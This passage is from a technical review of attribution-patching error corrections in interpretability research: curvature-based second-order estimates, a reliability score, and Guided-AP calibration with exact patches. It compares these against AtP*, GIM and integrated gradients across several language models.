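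E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation in the clean run, and δᵀHδ is another way to write f″(0). The remainder Φ arises because the curvature changes along the patch. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, then

|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ (1 − t)t dt = L₃‖δ‖³/6.

Halving the patch cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the limit on the remainder to an eighth.

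The second-order correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the ordinary gradient estimate. In the worked GELU example, the second derivative of the score at x = 2 is 0.108, so the correction is 0.054. This raises the estimate from −0.0002 to 0.054 and returns the component to roughly its right place in the ranking, although the estimate is now about a quarter larger than the true total effect of 0.044.

For an activation with 4,096 entries, the Hessian has almost 17 million. The correction needs only one number from it, which two backward passes can supply:

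1. Run the model on the clean prompt and compute the gradient g at the component, keeping a record of the calculation so that a second pass can differentiate g.
2. Multiply g by the fixed vector δ to get the single number g·δ.
3. Differentiate g·δ with respect to the activation. The result is the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

To shrink the remainder, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. Each step has a remainder of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the K steps together have at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the GELU example:

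| Steps | Estimated total effect | Error as a share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary estimate) | −0.0002 | 101% |
| 1 | 0.0538 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.0464 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.0440 | 1% |

To check the limit in real models, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The remainder stayed within the estimated limit for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. Three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, so some estimated limits were probably too low.

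### Does the error arise in the neuron or after it?

Zhang and Wang's main finding is that most of the error arises in later layers. They base this on the curvature of the whole downstream network, which was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). However, their comparison omits a slope that differs between neurons.

Their other measurements allow a more direct check. A researcher can patch a neuron before its activation function, by replacing the input z with z′, or after it, by replacing f(z) with f(z′). Both patches leave the rest of the model in the same state, so their exact effects are equal. The estimates differ because only the first one linearizes the neuron's own function. These are the median errors:

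| Model | Patch | Ordinary estimate | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | after it | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | before the activation function | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | after it | 6.2% | 6.1% |

If the samples of neurons are comparable, the neuron's own function causes most of the error for a typical neuron, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Moving the patch past that function removes more error than the second-order correction does and requires no extra computation. The softmax correction in AtP* uses the same idea for queries and keys.

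The conclusion holds for attention heads because the study patched their outputs, which come after the head's own softmax. All of the error must therefore arise later in the model.

Zhang and Wang recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons patched after the activation function, since the correction improves those estimates by only 2–7%. But that figure is based on medians, and the typical neuron can have an accurate estimate while a few important ones have estimates near zero. Kramár and colleagues found their severe misses among neurons patched in this way.

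### Errors on the most important heads

The main test of the correction covered 14 combinations of model and task. For each, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided the average by the range of the exact effects. The score was the log probability of the right answer. The contrast prompt swapped the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary, and had a random token in one position on the other tasks.

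| Model | Task | Ordinary | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M | John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 | end year of a war | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | completing facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M | completing facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

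With one step, the error on Pythia-410M more than doubled. The correction overshoots because the patch is large in that model and the curvature at its start poorly predicts the curvature along the rest. With five steps, the error fell slightly below that of the ordinary estimate.

The paper states that the one-step correction reduces the top-five error by 72–90% on attention heads. In its table of top-five errors, however, the reduction is between 4% and 62% in twelve of the fourteen settings and 92% in one, and the error increases for Pythia-410M on the name sentences. The 72–90% range matches a different table, which gives median reductions over all heads. Most heads have little effect on a given task, so those medians don't show how well the correction works on the heads that a search is meant to find.

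The results on completing facts are harder to interpret. Ten-point integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, left errors of 40.57% in Gemma 2 2B and 63.91% in Pythia-410M, almost the same as five curvature steps. Both methods approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so it is odd that they agree with each other but remain far from exact patching. The score might change abruptly over a stretch too short for either method to detect. Or the estimates and the exact measurements might describe slightly different patches, in which case part of the reported error does not come from the gradient approximation. Zhang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy.

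Five steps of the curvature method and ten-point integrated gradients each take ten backward passes per head. The two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the curvature method was slightly more accurate on the other two. Zhang and Wang also claim better accuracy with 3.5 times less compute on Pythia-410M, where five steps had an error of 18.03% and 35-point integrated gradients had an error of 18.47%. But ten-point integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% in the same setting, so the claim depends on comparing against the less accurate version of integrated gradients.

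### Head L4H11

The head L4H11 in GPT-2, which attribution patching underestimated by a factor of 4.4, shows what the correction can do for a single false negative:

| | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| ordinary estimate | 0.174 | 27 |
| one-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The correction changed the result of a search for the 26 heads with the largest true effects. The top 26 by ordinary estimate included 25 of them, and the top 26 by corrected estimate included all 26.

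In the paper's main example, curvature at the clean run accounted for only 0.230 (39%) of the missing 0.591. Higher-order terms accounted for the other 61%. This is weak evidence that a strongly non-linear function, such as a saturated softmax, caused the error. If mild curvature and near-cancellation had caused it, one correction step would probably have removed most of the error, as in the GELU example.

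Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, while the researchers who first mapped this circuit called it a previous-token head, a difference in labeling that doesn't affect the measurements.

### A score for unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the ordinary estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Î|.

An R of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by 10%. If R is near 1, the correction could double the estimate or reduce it to almost nothing. A higher R means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. L4H11 had an R of 1.32.

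R should be large when near-cancellation causes a false negative. Opposing slopes then make the denominator small, but the curvatures along the same paths need not cancel. The direct path, for example, may have almost no curvature to offset that of the indirect paths. Zhang and Wang don't test this, since they don't measure direct and indirect effects separately. It does hold in the GELU example:

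| x before and after | True total | Ordinary estimate | One-step correction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 2.5 | 0.0003 | −0.0425 | −0.0263 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 → 2.8 | 0.0275 | −0.0212 | 0.0278 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 → 3.0 | 0.0435 | −0.0002 | 0.0538 | about 230 |
| 2.2 → 3.2 | 0.0566 | 0.0209 | 0.0712 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 → 3.5 | 0.0703 | 0.0474 | 0.0846 | 0.79 |

R is by far the highest for the severe false negative. It is lowest for the false positive in the first row, even though that estimate is more than a hundred times too large, because R compares the curvature with the estimate and not with the unknown true effect.

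A component with almost no effect can also have a high R if its estimate is even closer to zero. The size of the curvature term helps tell the two cases apart. A correction of 0.054 would stand out among neurons that change the score by less than 0.001.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of R > 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of all components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score separated reliable from unreliable estimates much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects. That is encouraging for finding false negatives, because they have large true effects by definition.

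They recommend computing R for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. In GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with a reported 28% of the compute. But R already contains the curvature term, so once a researcher has computed R, the one-step correction takes a single addition. The threshold therefore saves compute only if the components above it get a correction that needs more compute, such as several steps or an exact patch.

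### The correction can take longer than exact patching

An exact patch takes one forward pass per component. A one-step curvature correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes, or about five times as much computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes. A five-step correction takes about 25 times as much. Curvature corrections are therefore worthwhile only if many components can share the same passes.

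Zhang and Wang describe such a shared calculation, in which two backward passes handle all components at once. But if δ contains the patches for all components, the result for component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the curvature that the correction needs. The other terms describe how the effect of patching i would change if every other component were patched too, which is not part of i's total effect. In the earlier example with the score bm, suppose b and m are both components, and the patch moves b from 2 to 0 and m from 1 to 0. The ordinary estimate for m is −2, which is exact. The shared calculation adds 1, giving −1, the same wrong value that EAP-IG approaches.

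These extra terms can be much larger than the one the correction needs. For each head in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues divided the combined size of its interactions with other heads (the square root of their summed squares) by its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152. A shared calculation over all heads would therefore mostly measure interactions.

Computing each component's curvature separately avoids this problem but loses the speed advantage over exact patching. In one timing test, a single Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the exact patches could be run in batches.

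This also weakens an argument Zhang and Wang make for their method at larger scale. They call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, while integrated gradients takes 10,240 forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang ran exact patching themselves to measure the errors.

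### Comparisons with AtP* and GIM

GIM changes the gradient at every later softmax, normalization and product, so Zhang and Wang's criticism that earlier fixes are only local does not apply to it. As noted earlier, it does not apply to GradDrop either. A fairer criticism is that neither method measures the curvature that causes the error.

In their test on Pythia-410M, the one-step correction reduced the error on attention heads by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP*. This comparison is poor evidence about AtP* because they wrote their own version of it. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which is not the procedure Kramár and colleagues defined. They also patched head outputs, while AtP*'s softmax correction applies only to queries and keys.

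GIM had larger top-five errors than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. On the name sentences in GPT-2, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. Yet in the test that included AtP*, GIM reduced the error on attention heads by 41%. GIM might improve the estimates for typical heads and worsen them for the most important ones, but the paper doesn't explain why the results differ.

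Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate joint effects, which Zhang and Wang accept is a separate goal, so the poor results don't count against GIM's main purpose. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the five-step correction scored 1.76 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the name sentences and 1.33 on multiple-choice questions, below GIM's 2.02 and 2.47. These scores don't measure how accurately either method estimates the effect of a single edge.

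### Correcting many estimates with a small exact sample

An exact patch reveals a component's true effect and also the error of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues use this second piece of information in a method called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works on one layer at a time:

1. Compute the ordinary estimate for every neuron in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, draw 64 neurons evenly from these groups, and patch them exactly.
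3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
4. Use another 192 exact patches on the largest remaining estimates.

The shift in step 3 helps if most errors have the same sign. In Gemma 2 9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43–51% of layer-prompt combinations, depending on the task. The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

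The researchers compared Guided-AP with a simpler use of the same computing time: patching as many of the components with the largest estimates as possible and leaving the rest uncorrected. In Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower on the name sentences, 26% lower on completing facts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. Some of the corrected errors were close to the limits of numerical precision. When they recomputed the exact effects with a more precise final step, the reductions in Gemma fell to 10–23%.

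The next table compares the methods on 30 groups of prompts in Gemma 2 9B. The error is the sum of absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of absolute effects, and the time is in seconds per layer.

| Method | Error, name sentences | Time | Error, completing facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary estimates | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
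| AtP* with exact patches | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| one-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| four-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336. The accuracy figures are less informative about the curvature methods because those methods corrected only these 256 neurons and left the other 98% with ordinary estimates. Even a perfect correction of the 256 would have left most of the total error. Guided-AP did better because its shift applies to every neuron.

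For the same reason, a lower total error doesn't mean that a method misses fewer important neurons, because it can come from small improvements to thousands of neurons that hardly matter. In these tests, the ordinary ranking with exact checks already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and so did Guided-AP.

A neuron with a large effect and an estimate near zero would usually go undetected. The common shift would change its estimate by the same small amount as every other neuron's, and step 4 would skip it because its estimate is small. It would be detected only if it were among the 64 sampled neurons, which has a probability of about 0.4%.

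### Correcting errors that recur across prompts

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task, which is more promising for near-cancellation. In the GELU example, the average error is 0.038 across the four rows other than the severe false negative. Adding this to the severe false negative's estimate of −0.0002 gives about 0.037, close to the true total of 0.044.

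Zhang and colleagues tested such corrections only on average effects over many prompts. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, choosing the attention heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On the fact-completion task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the measurements from the first 50 prompts directly as the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the estimates.

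The gains didn't extend to the other tasks. On name sentences, the correction increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly in Qwen3-8B. On subject-verb agreement, the improvements were too uncertain to establish a benefit. The choice of measurements may be part of the problem. The method measures a head only on calibration prompts where the head's estimate is large, and its errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere. Heads whose estimates are small on every calibration prompt get no correction, and the measurements covered only 10–28% of heads.

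The exact measurements can also help a researcher decide which heads to patch on later prompts. This requires the typical size of a head's error, while correcting an average also requires the sign. If a head's error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the others, its average needs no correction, but each estimate is still wrong and worth checking. Compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute, choosing heads this way with 16 exact patches per prompt reduced the error on name sentences by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

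Learning from earlier prompts is worth the extra compute only in long analyses. Where correcting averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for the compute it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For choosing which heads to patch, they project 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 patches on each. In shorter analyses, using the same compute to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates gives a lower error.
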